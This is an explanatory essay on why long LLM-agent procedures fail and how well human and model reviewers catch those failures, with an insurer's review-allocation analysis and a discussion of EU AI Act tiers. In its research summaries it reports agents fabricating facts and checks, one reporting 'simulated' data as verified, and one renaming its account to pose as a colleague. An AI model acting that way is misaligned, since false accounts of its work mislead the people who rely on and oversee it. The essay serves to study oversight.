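In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed 95 failed runs from two public collections and identified the earliest fault that led to each failure. In 88 of the runs, a team of agents was trying to answer benchmark questions. Some teams used Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. Others used CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a group of agents with expert roles.

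| Type of fault | What happened | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision | The agent had adequate information but chose badly | 40 | 42% |
| Fabrication | The agent asserted a fact, result or check that it had never obtained | 25 | 26% |
| Misread or dropped observation | The agent had the information in its input but misread or ignored it | 10 | 11% |
| Coordination | A handoff between agents went wrong | 8 | 8% |
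| Interface | A tool or the agent's connection to it failed | 7 | 7% |
| Specification | The task description was defective and the agent could not have known | 4 | 4% |
| Environment | An external system failed | 1 | 1% |

In the 88 question-answering runs, the fault occurred at a median of 18% of the way through. The median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 88% of those 68 runs, an agent had this evidence but did not act on it. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In one case, an agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Something flagged a problem in 29 runs, but the response never fully removed the fault. Typically, the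 response was a new plan that changed the next action but was still based on the same false belief.

These figures make agents look worse at noticing errors than they are, because the collections contain only failed runs. When an agent finds and fixes a serious error, the run often succeeds and so never enters the collections. Even in some failed runs, agents fixed one error before another caused the failure.

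A language model, Claude, did the annotation, and nobody has yet checked its records against human annotations of the same kind. A partial check is possible because people had already marked the decisive mistake in each of the 88 question-answering runs. Claude placed the origin within one step of that mistake in 59% of the runs, and usually earlier when the two differed. The fault types are less certain, and Wang and colleagues expect a human check to change some of them.

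The shares also depend on the system. Fabrication was the original fault in 39% of the CaptainAgent runs but only 7% of the Magentic-One runs. Both collections date from 2025, so the table is a poor guide to how often today's agents make each type of error.

Some of the failures came from outside the agents. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in the full collection, the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator. In 25 of these, the harness then submitted a final answer that no agent had written. The collection's human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator for 21 of those 25 failures.

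### Early errors in long tasks

A language model following a long, exact procedure to calculate an insurance payout could open an outdated depreciation table at step 5 and carry out the other 235 steps perfectly. The payout would still be wrong because of that one bad choice. Longer tasks can contain more such choices, so failure rates could rise with length even without mistakes in execution.

Restarting from a saved copy might not correct such a choice. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have repeated it. They based these judgments on the logs and did not rerun any agents.

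The early position of the faults is weaker evidence against slips than it seems, because compounding slips also produce early first errors. If every step carries the same risk and a share $s$ of runs succeed, the median position of the first error among the failed runs is

$$x = \frac{\ln\left(\frac{1+s}{2}\right)}{\ln s},$$

measured as a fraction of the run. For a system that succeeds 40% of the time, this is 39% of the way through. A median of 18% would require a success rate of only about 2%, so the faults probably came earlier than equal risk at every step would predict.

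However, failure can make a run longer, which makes the fault look earlier relative to the whole run. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. An insurer that sorts its logs by number of steps could find that long runs fail more often only because stuck agents keep running.

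The types of fault are more informative, but they don't show that ambiguous judgment is the main cause of failure. A "wrong decision" in the table is one the agent had enough information to get right, and no reasonable person would have renamed the account. Fabrications and misread observations, which make up 37% of the faults, are closer to mistakes in carrying out a step. Only four runs went wrong because of a defective task description, but benchmark questions with known answers leave little room for ambiguity.

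Faults may also come later in other kinds of work. *Failure as a Process* (2026), which Wang and colleagues cite, found that the first error usually came early in 1,794 runs of coding agents. But *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that first errors tended to come later in customer-service tasks. Agents often began correctly and then broke a policy or misunderstood a new request. Handling an insurance claim is more like those tasks than like the research questions, so an insurer can't assume that checking the first few steps is enough.

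### Checkers that miss the first error

One way to find such faults is to have another model read the log. Fan and colleagues tested this on 1,000 runs with a total of 8,509 steps, covering research questions, tool use and customer service. Two people independently labelled every step as correct, neutral or wrong. They agreed on 89% of steps, with a kappa of 0.77, and settled the rest by discussion. Once an agent made an error, later steps that depended on it also counted as wrong until the agent corrected it.

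The researchers then asked 20 models to label the same steps. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning turned on, matched the human labels on 81.6% of steps. But it identified the first error correctly in only 65.8% of runs, even with credit for finding no errors in error-free runs. Recognising that a run has gone wrong is easier than finding its first error, because one early error can make many later steps wrong.

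The checkers did worse on the longest quarter of runs. Agreement on individual steps fell by 4 to 13 points, depending on the model, and accuracy in locating the first error fell by 11 to 22. Longer runs have more steps where the first error could be, but they are often harder in other ways too, so length may not explain the whole drop. Whatever the cause, if a checker traces an error to line 40 of an insurance claim when it began with the choice of table, correcting line 40 leaves the other lines wrong.

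The two models whose errors Fan and colleagues examined most closely also called steps correct too often. A checker's access to the sources matters as well. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed drafts that another model had written from packets of filings, and some of the drafts contained planted defects. It caught none of the defects with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all with nine. There were only 25 defective drafts at each level, but the result suggests that rereading a draft without its sources can be nearly useless.

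Using several checkers can help because they miss different errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, which Litvak had made by deleting information. The test did not measure false alarms, so it doesn't show how much time an author would waste on them.

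### People checking an agent's work

People also miss errors in work that looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed automatic tests that revealed the problem in two others, and passed the tests but contained a silent defect in the last two. The participants knew the tests covered only basic functions.

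In one task, the agent had to write a function that added up a member's charges and subtracted refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Anyone who tested it with a charge and an equal refund would have seen the error, because the balance should have been zero.

Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39%). They did some checking beyond the required tests in 65 cases, so lack of effort doesn't explain all the misses. But in 23 cases the checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five others, participants produced a result that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

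The 39% figure depends heavily on the choice of defects. Participants fixed the defect in 75% of attempts at the billing task, but in 8% of attempts at the hardest task. The catch rate for one kind of work may therefore not predict the rate for another well.

People reviewing long logs can also miss an agent's errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people supervising a web-browsing agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Only two of the 12 noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price.

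The researchers then designed a better display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant evidence. Twelve other employees of a large technology company each judged eight finished answers, half with the new display and half with the original log. They had about five minutes per answer. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Original log | New display |
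|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display helped participants recognise errors faster, but it did not help them catch more, and they felt surer of the wrong answers they accepted. With only 12 participants, the experiment can't rule out a modest improvement. Participants often checked parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere. In an earlier study with other displays, several accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable. A reviewer at an insurer might likewise re-add the 60 payouts without checking whether the depreciation table was the right one.

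### Experience and rare errors

More experienced reviewers catch more errors, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of mammograms correctly.

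| Experience | Programmers: silent defects fixed | Radiologists: correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 16.7% | 19.8% |
| Intermediate | 39.1% | 24.8% |
| Most | 57.1% | 45.5% |

The programming figures are imprecise because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and the suggestions given to the radiologists were simulated rather than generated by a language model. Still, both experiments suggest that knowledge of the work helps people notice errors. Familiarity with AI tools made no detectable difference among the programmers, so training staff to use an agent may not prepare them to check it.

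The experiments may overstate how many errors people catch in ordinary work, where errors are usually rarer. A third of the programming tasks had silent defects, and half of the browser agent's answers and 30% of the suggestions in the main set of mammograms were wrong. After a run of correct results, a reviewer has less reason to look closely. The programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second result comes from only six people, so this is weak evidence that vigilance fades quickly.

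AI reviewers can also check less when they expect few errors. In one experiment in *Counting the Bandages*, 30% of drafts were defective. The reviewing model made about seven fewer lookups per draft when told the rate was 3% than when told the truth. This isn't direct evidence about people, but it means that replacing a complacent person with a model may not solve the problem.

On the other hand, participants in an experiment have little at stake. One programmer said that the tasks felt unimportant and that he or she would check a high-stakes task more. Dissanayake and colleagues found no sign that fatigue reduced detection over the six tasks. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their first solutions performed. But six short tasks are very different from a full day of reviewing claims, and the improvement from feedback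 could have hidden some effect of fatigue.

### What the reviewer can compare with

How well review works also depends on what the reviewer can compare the output with. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, distinguishes errors of commission, such as a misquoted source, from errors of omission, such as a relevant case that the model left out. A reviewer can find a misquotation by opening the source, but has to redo the search to find a missing case because nothing in the draft points to it.

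*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 drafts that found six omissions and one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the fabrication, but the least experienced one left it in. The omissions may have mattered less, because physicians who wrote the same notes by hand left out the same item in 21 of 36 cases.

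Review can work very well when the errors are visible. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, but that omissions may be especially hard to spot. An insurer can make some omissions visible by giving the reviewer a complete list to compare with. If the owner listed 60 damaged items and the model priced 59, a count shows that one is missing.

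No such comparison can settle whether the leak was sudden or gradual. A reviewer can check that the plumber's report mentions corrosion, but can only offer another opinion about what the corrosion means. If the reviewer overrules the model, the insurer can't tell whether the reviewer caught an error. If the reviewer agrees, the model's answer may have influenced that opinion, as the suggestions influenced the radiologists.

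The share of decisions that reviewers overrule doesn't measure how many errors they catch. An insurer could measure how much the model's answers influence its claims handlers by having them decide a sample of claims without seeing those answers. If they agree with the model much less often on those claims than on comparable ones where they see its answer first, much of the usual agreement comes from the model's influence.

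### Invented cases in court filings

A citation to a court case that doesn't exist is one of the easiest errors to check. But in 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about such material. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reported a count of 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026.

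Most of these cases involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Often, no professional reviewed their filings. Many other cases came from lawyers, who are responsible for what they file. In an Arizona case reported by Cronkite News (2025), a judge found that 12 of the 19 cases cited in a lawyer's brief were "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported". Some of the citations included case numbers and the initials of real judges, so they looked genuine to anyone who did not look them up.

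In at least some of these cases, the lawyer did not check the citations. Charlotin lists *Mortazavi v. Booz Allen Hamilton*, in which a lawyer admitted using AI to draft a motion without independently verifying the citations, and received a $2,500 sanction. Riana Pfefferkorn, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses on the use of AI.

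Specialised tools also need checking. A 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that leading AI tools for legal research hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

Software can check whether a cited case exists. The Free Law Project, where Hicks works, offers free tools that do this by comparing citations with court records. Someone still has to read the case to see whether the brief describes it correctly. In the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*, the defendants pointed out invented quotations in a brief. The other side's lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases (Brinsa, 2026, *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*).

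These cases show that professionals can miss an error even when it is unambiguous and easy to check. They don't show how often this happens, because the database doesn't include invented citations that lawyers found and removed before filing.

### Why the count gives no error rate

The number of cases in the database depends on much more than how often models invent citations:

$$\text{cases counted} = N \times P(\text{fake}) \times P(\text{noticed} \mid \text{fake}) \times P(\text{recorded} \mid \text{noticed})$$

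Here $N$ is the number of filings prepared with AI, and $P(\text{fake})$ is the chance that such a filing still contains invented material when it reaches the court. Nobody knows any of the quantities on the right. The database's 2,334 cases would correspond to about 4,700 affected filings if it captures half of them, and to more than 230,000 if it captures only one in a hundred. Even if we knew the true number of affected filings, we would still need $N$ to calculate a rate.

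Charlotin writes that the database doesn't track all fake citations. With some exceptions, it covers only decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. A fake case doesn't appear if the opposing lawyer misses it or a judge deals with it without writing a decision.

The geographical pattern is also hard to interpret. In June 2026, 1,116 of about 1,600 cases came from the United States, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). But Charlotin told Robert that the database covers American courts especially well, since their records are easier to get.

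Trends in the count need similar caution. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported a total of 712 in late December 2025, and the count more than tripled over the next eleven months. But the quarterly figures fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 in the fourth quarter by late November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and he doesn't think there are that many cases overall. The decline could also mean that more lawyers check their citations, or that judges write about fewer of the fakes they find.

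Some of the decline may disappear as more cases from recent quarters come to light. If the quarterly figures go by decision date, 944 of the 2,334 cases were decided before 2026. The database had only 712 cases at the end of 2025, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 of them later.

Measuring an error rate requires checking a known set of documents, whether or not anyone has complained about them. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. Preprint moderation and journal publication caught only a fraction of such errors. We can't calculate a language model's error rate from this audit, because nobody knows how many of the references a model wrote.

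## Rules that decide what people review

Most organisations don't know how often their models err or how many errors their reviewers catch, but they still have to decide which work people will check. Many use risk tiers, which are classes of uses for which a rule sets a fixed level of human review or legal duty. Tiers that follow the rule of thumb require review of judgments but not of procedures, which makes sense only if procedures are safer.

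### Europe's exemption for narrow tasks

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, such as deciding who gets public benefits or scoring people's credit. High-risk systems must meet requirements that include accuracy and human oversight. Article 6(3) lets the provider, usually the company that developed the system, exempt it from high-risk status if its purpose is one of four things:

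- to perform a narrow procedural task
- to improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- to detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- to perform a preparatory task for an assessment

The exemption is never open to a system that profiles people, for example by predicting their health or reliability from personal data.

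The Act exempts such systems because they typically don't materially influence the outcome of a decision, which doesn't show how often they err. Still, lighter duties for "procedural" tasks sound a lot like the rule of thumb, so much depends on what "narrow" means.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret "narrow procedural task" strictly. Such a task may change the format of data or sort it into fixed categories. For example, a system for visa applications may scan documents, file them in folders such as "travel itinerary" and mark exact duplicates. It loses the exemption if it ranks documents by merit or labels some "less useful", because that is a value judgment about the evidence. Likewise, a preparatory system may point an official to the relevant legal provisions, but it may not evaluate the case.

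Adding a human reviewer doesn't exempt a system from being classified as high-risk. The European Commission reasons that a person's involvement can't change what a system is for, and that human oversight is already required for high-risk systems. The reviewer's role matters only as evidence that the system's own task is narrow or preparatory. A system that recommends whether someone should get unemployment benefit, how much and for how long, is therefore high-risk even if a case handler makes the final decision. A system that flags applications for possible fraud is also high-risk, even though a person then investigates them.

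The draft also covers AI agents. An authority might split a benefit decision among several agents, with one reading the documents, another looking up the rates and a third calculating the amount. Each task might seem narrow, but the Commission would assess the system as a whole. A component can keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and its output doesn't materially influence the individual case. One paragraph of the draft, read alone, would deny the exemption to any part of an agentic system. An earlier paragraph limits this to cases where the agents' linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, and this narrower reading is more plausible.

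### A draft text and later dates

The May 2026 guidelines appear to be the latest version. Secure Privacy, a company that writes about compliance with the Act, reports that the European Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final text by the end of 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which covers developments up to 24 November, mentions no final guidelines. Even a final version would not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission can also change the conditions in Article 6(3) through a delegated act, which Parliament and the member states can block.

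The duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards were late. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had come out by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated that month.

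The amendment left Article 6(3) unchanged but simplified the paperwork for exempted systems. Providers must still write down why they think the exemption applies and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment. These requirements give outsiders some way to find a system that its provider has put in the wrong tier, but not to find out whether the system makes many mistakes.

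### Other ways of sorting the work

Three of the rules and frameworks from the beginning of this reference sort work differently. They disagree most about a long calculation that involves no discretion:

| Rule or framework | What decides the level of review | A long calculation without discretion |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | What the system is for, and whether it materially influences a decision | High-risk if it sets the amount of an essential public benefit |
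| Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedures Act | Whether a legal provision permits automation, and whether the authority has discretion | An authority may fully automate it with legal permission, unless the measure also has to be simple |
| Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide (Australia) | Whether the decision involves discretion, and how serious and reversible its effects are | Generally suitable for automation, with more scrutiny if an error could do serious harm |
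| EPAM's four tiers | How well defined the rules are, and how much is at stake | Highest autonomy, with people handling exceptions |

The German and Australian rules, or the principles they repeat, are older than the widespread use of language models in offices. They make most sense if "automation" means a conventional program. If an authority has a language model do the calculation instead, the result of the legal test is the same, but the authority loses the assurance that a conventional program provided.

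The AI Act classifies a system more by what its output is used for than by the technology that produces it, so a system that calculates sickness benefit stays in the high-risk tier no matter how mechanical the calculation is.

### Do these rules put reviewers in the wrong place?

If long procedures fail more often than people expect, and reviewers rarely notice the failures, then a rule that exempts "procedural" work from human review could remove people from where they would prevent the most errors. This objection partly applies to several of the rules in the table, but it applies less to the AI Act than the Act's wording suggests.

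The Act's defenders can reply that Annex III selects uses in which a mistake could seriously affect someone's health, safety or rights, and that the Act's tiers are not meant to predict errors. People who apply for public benefits often depend on them and have little power against the authority, so a wrongful refusal can do great harm even if rare. Arguably, an official should also be answerable for the refusal, whatever the error rate. A claimant may want someone to explain the decision and consider new facts, which a more accurate calculation wouldn't provide.

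The word "narrow" also excludes many long procedures. The European Commission counts deciding the level of a benefit as part of evaluating eligibility, and notes that authorities generally do this using pre-defined criteria. A 240-step benefit calculation is therefore high-risk even if every step has one right answer. Under the rule on combined systems, a provider can't avoid this classification by splitting the calculation into 240 tasks and calling each one narrow.

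The reply is weaker for some tasks that the draft exempts, such as summarising medical reports for a case handler who decides on healthcare benefits. The Commission justifies this exemption partly by saying that the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports. But if a summary omits a diagnosis, the case handler has no reason to look for it, and a case handler who reads every report in full hardly needs the summary. The exemption therefore still relies on human checking, of a kind that people do badly.

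The draft also exempts the translation of benefit applications, on the grounds that translation is a necessary step that doesn't decide eligibility. But a translation that drops the word "not" could easily decide it, and a case handler who can't read the original is unlikely to notice the error.

Data extraction is harder to classify. The Act's recitals give turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task, but the draft withholds the exemption from components that structure or feed outputs with a material influence on an individual case. A model that copies 60 prices from receipts into a table fits the recitals' example, but if the table determines a payment, the model also fits the draft's exclusion. The stricter reading seems right to me in substance, since one misread price changes the payment, but providers assess their own systems and some will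 prefer the looser one.

The flooded flat is outside the Act's list because, for insurance, Annex III covers only risk assessment and pricing in life and health policies, not home insurance. Even for health insurance, the Commission puts claims management outside the high-risk category, including systems that check whether a claim is valid or work out how much to pay. A similar system would be high-risk if a public authority used it for sickness benefit. The work is much the same, so the difference reflects which uses the legislators chose to list.

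An insurer must therefore choose its own tiers, and the charge is most convincing here. In EPAM's top tier, people step in only for exceptions, but a silent calculation error doesn't raise one. If an insurer has a language model do the calculation and assumes that rule-based work is safe, nobody will look at the payouts that most need checking. That assumption is reasonable only where a tested program applies the rules.

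Putting a system in the right tier also doesn't determine what its reviewers should examine. A benefits authority could meet its human oversight duty by having someone read each recommendation without redoing any calculations. For every claim, an insurer also has to choose whether a reviewer redoes the calculation or only reads the recommendation.

### Two hundred reviews a day

Suppose an insurer is deciding how to use the 200 reviews its staff can do each day. Each review covers either the coverage decision or the payout calculation on one randomly chosen claim, and both take the same time. Suppose also that the model gets 10% of coverage decisions wrong, and reviewers catch 60% of those errors. In calculations, it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, and reviewers catch 30% of wrong payouts. The catch rates are guesses, because measured rates varied too much between kinds of error for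 any single figure to be safe to borrow.

Reviewing only decisions catches $200 \times 0.10 \times 0.60 = 12$ errors a day. If slips are independent and nobody repairs them, reviewing only calculations of $n$ steps catches

$$200 \times (1-0.999^n) \times 0.30.$$

| Steps in the calculation | Payouts that are wrong | Errors caught by reviewing 200 calculations |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5.8% | 3.5 |
| 240 | 21.3% | 12.8 |
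| 600 | 45.1% | 27.1 |

For short calculations, the rule of thumb is right and the reviewers should look at decisions. For a calculation of 600 steps, following it would miss more than half of the errors that the same staff could catch. The two uses of their time are equal when

$$n = \frac{\ln\left(1-\frac{0.10 \times 0.60}{0.30}\right)}{\ln 0.999} \approx 223 \text{ steps}.$$

The claim for the flooded flat, with about 240 steps, is just past this point. For practical purposes it is a tie.

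The break-even length is very sensitive to the assumptions. With a step accuracy of 0.9999, it rises to about 2,200 steps, so a better model could make the insurer's current allocation wrong. If reviewers catch only 15% of wrong payouts, it rises to about 511 steps. If they catch 6% or less, reviewing calculations catches no more errors than reviewing decisions, however long the calculations are. Even when the error rate is high, therefore, human review is justified only if reviewers can find the errors.

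Checking 600 steps probably also takes longer than rereading a plumber's report. If it takes three times as long, the staff can check only 67 calculations a day and will catch about nine errors, fewer than the 12 they would catch by reviewing decisions. They may also catch a smaller share of the errors in long calculations, as the models that served as checkers did on longer runs.

The insurer can split its reviews between calculations and decisions. Suppose it receives 100 claims a day with 600-step calculations and many more with 60-step ones. Checking the calculation on each of the 100 long claims catches 13.5 errors, and using the other 100 reviews on decisions catches six wrong ones. That makes 19.5 in total, compared with 12 from reviewing decisions alone. The insurer could get this result with a review tier based on the length of the calculation, but not with one that separates "rules"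 from "judgment".

### When the errors cost different amounts

To compare harm instead of counting errors, the insurer can multiply each number of errors by the average loss that catching one of them prevents. This changes the length at which the two kinds of review are equally useful:

| Assumed losses | Break-even length |
|---|---|
| Every error costs the same | 223 steps |
| A wrong decision costs €2,000 and a wrong payout €800 | 693 steps |
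| The same, but claimants would get half of the wrong decisions corrected anyway | 288 steps |
| A wrong decision costs €800 and a wrong payout €2,000 | 83 steps |

The third row matters because review prevents harm only if nobody else would have caught the error. Owners have a reason to dispute refusals, so an insurer that compares only the size of the losses would tend to put too many reviewers on refusals and too few on calculations.

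The reply from stakes and rights can be included in this calculation as a weight. Someone who thinks a wrongful refusal is a serious injustice can count it as ten times worse than its cost in euros, and reviewing decisions will then nearly always be the better option. That weighting is legitimate, and measuring error rates can't refute it. But it should be explicit, because an insurer that says it reviews decisions to reduce total financial losses is making a different claim, which could be disproved using its own records.

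An error in a €500,000 house fire claim may cost an insurer more than hundreds of errors in laptop claims, even if only one claim in a thousand is that large. Reviewing every claim above a set amount is a simple way to deal with this, and the insurer doesn't have to decide whether judgment or calculation is riskier.

### A script that recomputes the payout

The 200 reviews are based on the assumption that only people can guard against wrong calculations. A short script is better for many of these calculations. Of the four steps for each of the 60 damaged items, only the first, finding its category, requires some understanding of the item. A script can do the other three and add up the results. If the script takes prices and ages from the form the owner filled in, the model has 60 steps left instead of 240.

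At the same step accuracy, the share of wrong payouts then falls from 21.3% to 5.8%. If the insurer handles 1,000 such claims a day, the script prevents about 155 wrong payouts, whereas 200 human reviews of the calculations would have caught 13. The script prevents more because its accuracy doesn't decline with fatigue and because it covers every claim, including the 800 that nobody had time to review.

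The script also changes what the reviewers should check. Once it is running, checking the calculation on 200 claims would catch only 3.5 errors a day, all of them wrong categories, while checking decisions would still catch 12. The insurer should now follow the rule of thumb, but this is because the script does most of the procedure. Before the script, the two kinds of review were about equally useful.

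The insurer could also let the model finish the whole calculation and compare its total with the script's. This costs more than just using the script's figure and doesn't make the payout more accurate. During a trial, though, it is a cheap way to measure the model's step accuracy on real claims, which the insurer needs to know to allocate reviewers.

A script can also be wrong, for example if someone loads last year's depreciation table. Such an error affects nearly every claim, so comparing the script's results with a few dozen closed claims that experienced handlers calculated by hand would probably reveal it.

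### Can a model tell which rules a script can check?

An insurer's policy may contain hundreds of conditions, and someone has to decide which ones a script can check. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, tested whether language models can make this distinction. For example, a rule may require a firm to disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A script can compare the dates, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" takes judgment. If a script checks both parts, it might accept any disclosure that mentions a conflict, and nobody will have judged whether the firm left out an important one. If a model checks both, the firm wastes money on comparing dates. The first mistake is more dangerous because nothing signals that it has happened.

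Rhodes collected 832 such conditions from six sources and had four models from three developers label each as checkable or as needing judgment. The models agreed almost perfectly on two sets of clear cases, with kappas of 0.92 to 0.99. On conditions from the AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, which oversees US brokers, kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. GPT-4o mislabeled 74% of the checkable conditions as needing judgment, while Llama-3.1-70B mislabeled 37% of those needing judgment as checkable.

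On the rules of one working credit agent, GPT-4o was the least cautious of the four models and called 71% of the judgments checkable, which weakens the case for a cautious organisation to choose it. The other three also leaned this way, calling 29% to 62% of the judgments checkable. Rhodes suggests that rules for agents look mechanical because they mention database fields. For example, one rule forbids the agent to set "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. A script can easily read that field, but the agent fills it in, so the value only shows what the agent believes.

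An insurer could easily make the same mistake with the corroded pipe. Suppose its software pays a claim only if the field "damage_sudden" is true. If the model fills in that field after reading the plumber's report, it has already made the contested judgment, and the script only applies the result. Yet the check looks like part of the exact procedure, and a tier system would probably treat it as rule-based.

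Accepting only unanimous answers from several models helped on the regulatory text. When all four models called a condition checkable, they were right 97% of the time, but this covered only 21% of the checkable conditions. On the credit agent's rules, unanimous answers were right only 83% of the time because the models shared the same bias. More detailed instructions did not solve the problem. Given a decision procedure and worked examples, the models agreed on 71 regulatory conditions they had previously disagreed on, but they were right on only 58% of them. Calling all 71 checkable would have been right 75% of the time.

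Rhodes's alternative is to test the script itself. The method accepts a script only if it reads fields that the agent can't write, if changing a relevant field can change the result, and if rewording the record leaves the result the same. On the credit agent's 73 conditions, it accepted 20 scripts, 17 of them for conditions that were checkable. Unanimous voting had accepted 41 conditions, 34 of them correctly. The new method reduced the dangerous mistakes, which are wrongly accepted conditions, from seven to three. But it left far more work for a judge, and Rhodes acknowledges that it missed its target. It also can't tell whether a script covers the whole rule. For example, the script for one three-part obligation checked only one part.

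The result for the credit agent is less certain than the percentages suggest because it depends on only 24 judgment conditions. Twenty of these were mixed cases that the rule-set marks for both kinds of checking, so counting them as checkable leaves four. For the regulatory text, a model produced most of the labels treated as correct. The four models are also fairly old, though a newer reasoning model that Rhodes added was even less cautious and called 92% of the agent's judgment conditions checkable.

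An insurer is probably better off sorting the conditions once by hand. Its policies change a few times a year, and a claims handler and a programmer could go through several hundred conditions in a few days. A model can suggest candidates, but they should check most carefully the conditions that mention a field, and ask who fills it in.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

Scripts only help with the parts of a claim that fit into code. The other remedies address different failures:

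| Remedy | What it prevents | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Script or recomputation | Slips, on every claim | Rules that fit into code and reliable inputs |
| Question before work starts | Misreadings of an incomplete rule | Someone who knows the intended answer |
| Checkpoint | Early errors that spread, and actions nobody can undo | An intermediate result that someone or something can verify |
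| Random sample | Few errors directly, but it measures how many there are | An independent reworking of each sampled claim |
| Expert decision | A contested question going to one unexamined reading | A way to recognise contested cases, and the expert's time |

**Questions.** If the policy has a gap, such as the one about part years, a script or a second model may repeat the first model's misreading. Adding the missing sentence takes less work than reviewing all the affected claims. Agents often don't flag such gaps, so the insurer should look for them itself. It could run the model on 50 closed claims and ask a handler to explain every payout that differs from the original.

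**Checkpoints.** Splitting a 600-step calculation into ten batches of 60 saves many steps if each batch can be checked exactly, for example against a control total. At a step accuracy of 0.999, a full run is correct 55% of the time, so repeating it until the result is right takes about 1,090 steps on average. With a check after each batch, the model repeats only the faulty batches and takes about 640 steps in total.

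Checkpoints with human reviewers help less. If a reviewer catches 30% of faulty batches and every caught error is repaired correctly, 66% of payouts are right after ten checkpoints. A single review at the end that catches 30% of wrong payouts gives 68%, with a tenth as many reviews. Human checkpoints are therefore worthwhile only if shorter batches make errors easier to spot, or if the insurer puts them at a few important places. Good places are just after the model chooses the depreciation table, which affects all 60 items, and just before the payment goes out.

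**Sampling.** These choices depend on error rates and catch rates that most organisations don't know. An insurer can estimate them from a random sample, but ordinary review would be misleading because reviewers miss errors. In the example with 240 steps, they would find errors in 6.0% of decisions and 6.4% of payouts, so the insurer would conclude that the two kinds of work are about equally reliable. The true rates are 10% and 21%. To avoid this mistake, the insurer needs a second person or a script to redo the sampled calculations without seeing the model's answer. It can measure the reviewers' catch rate separately by planting known errors among their claims.

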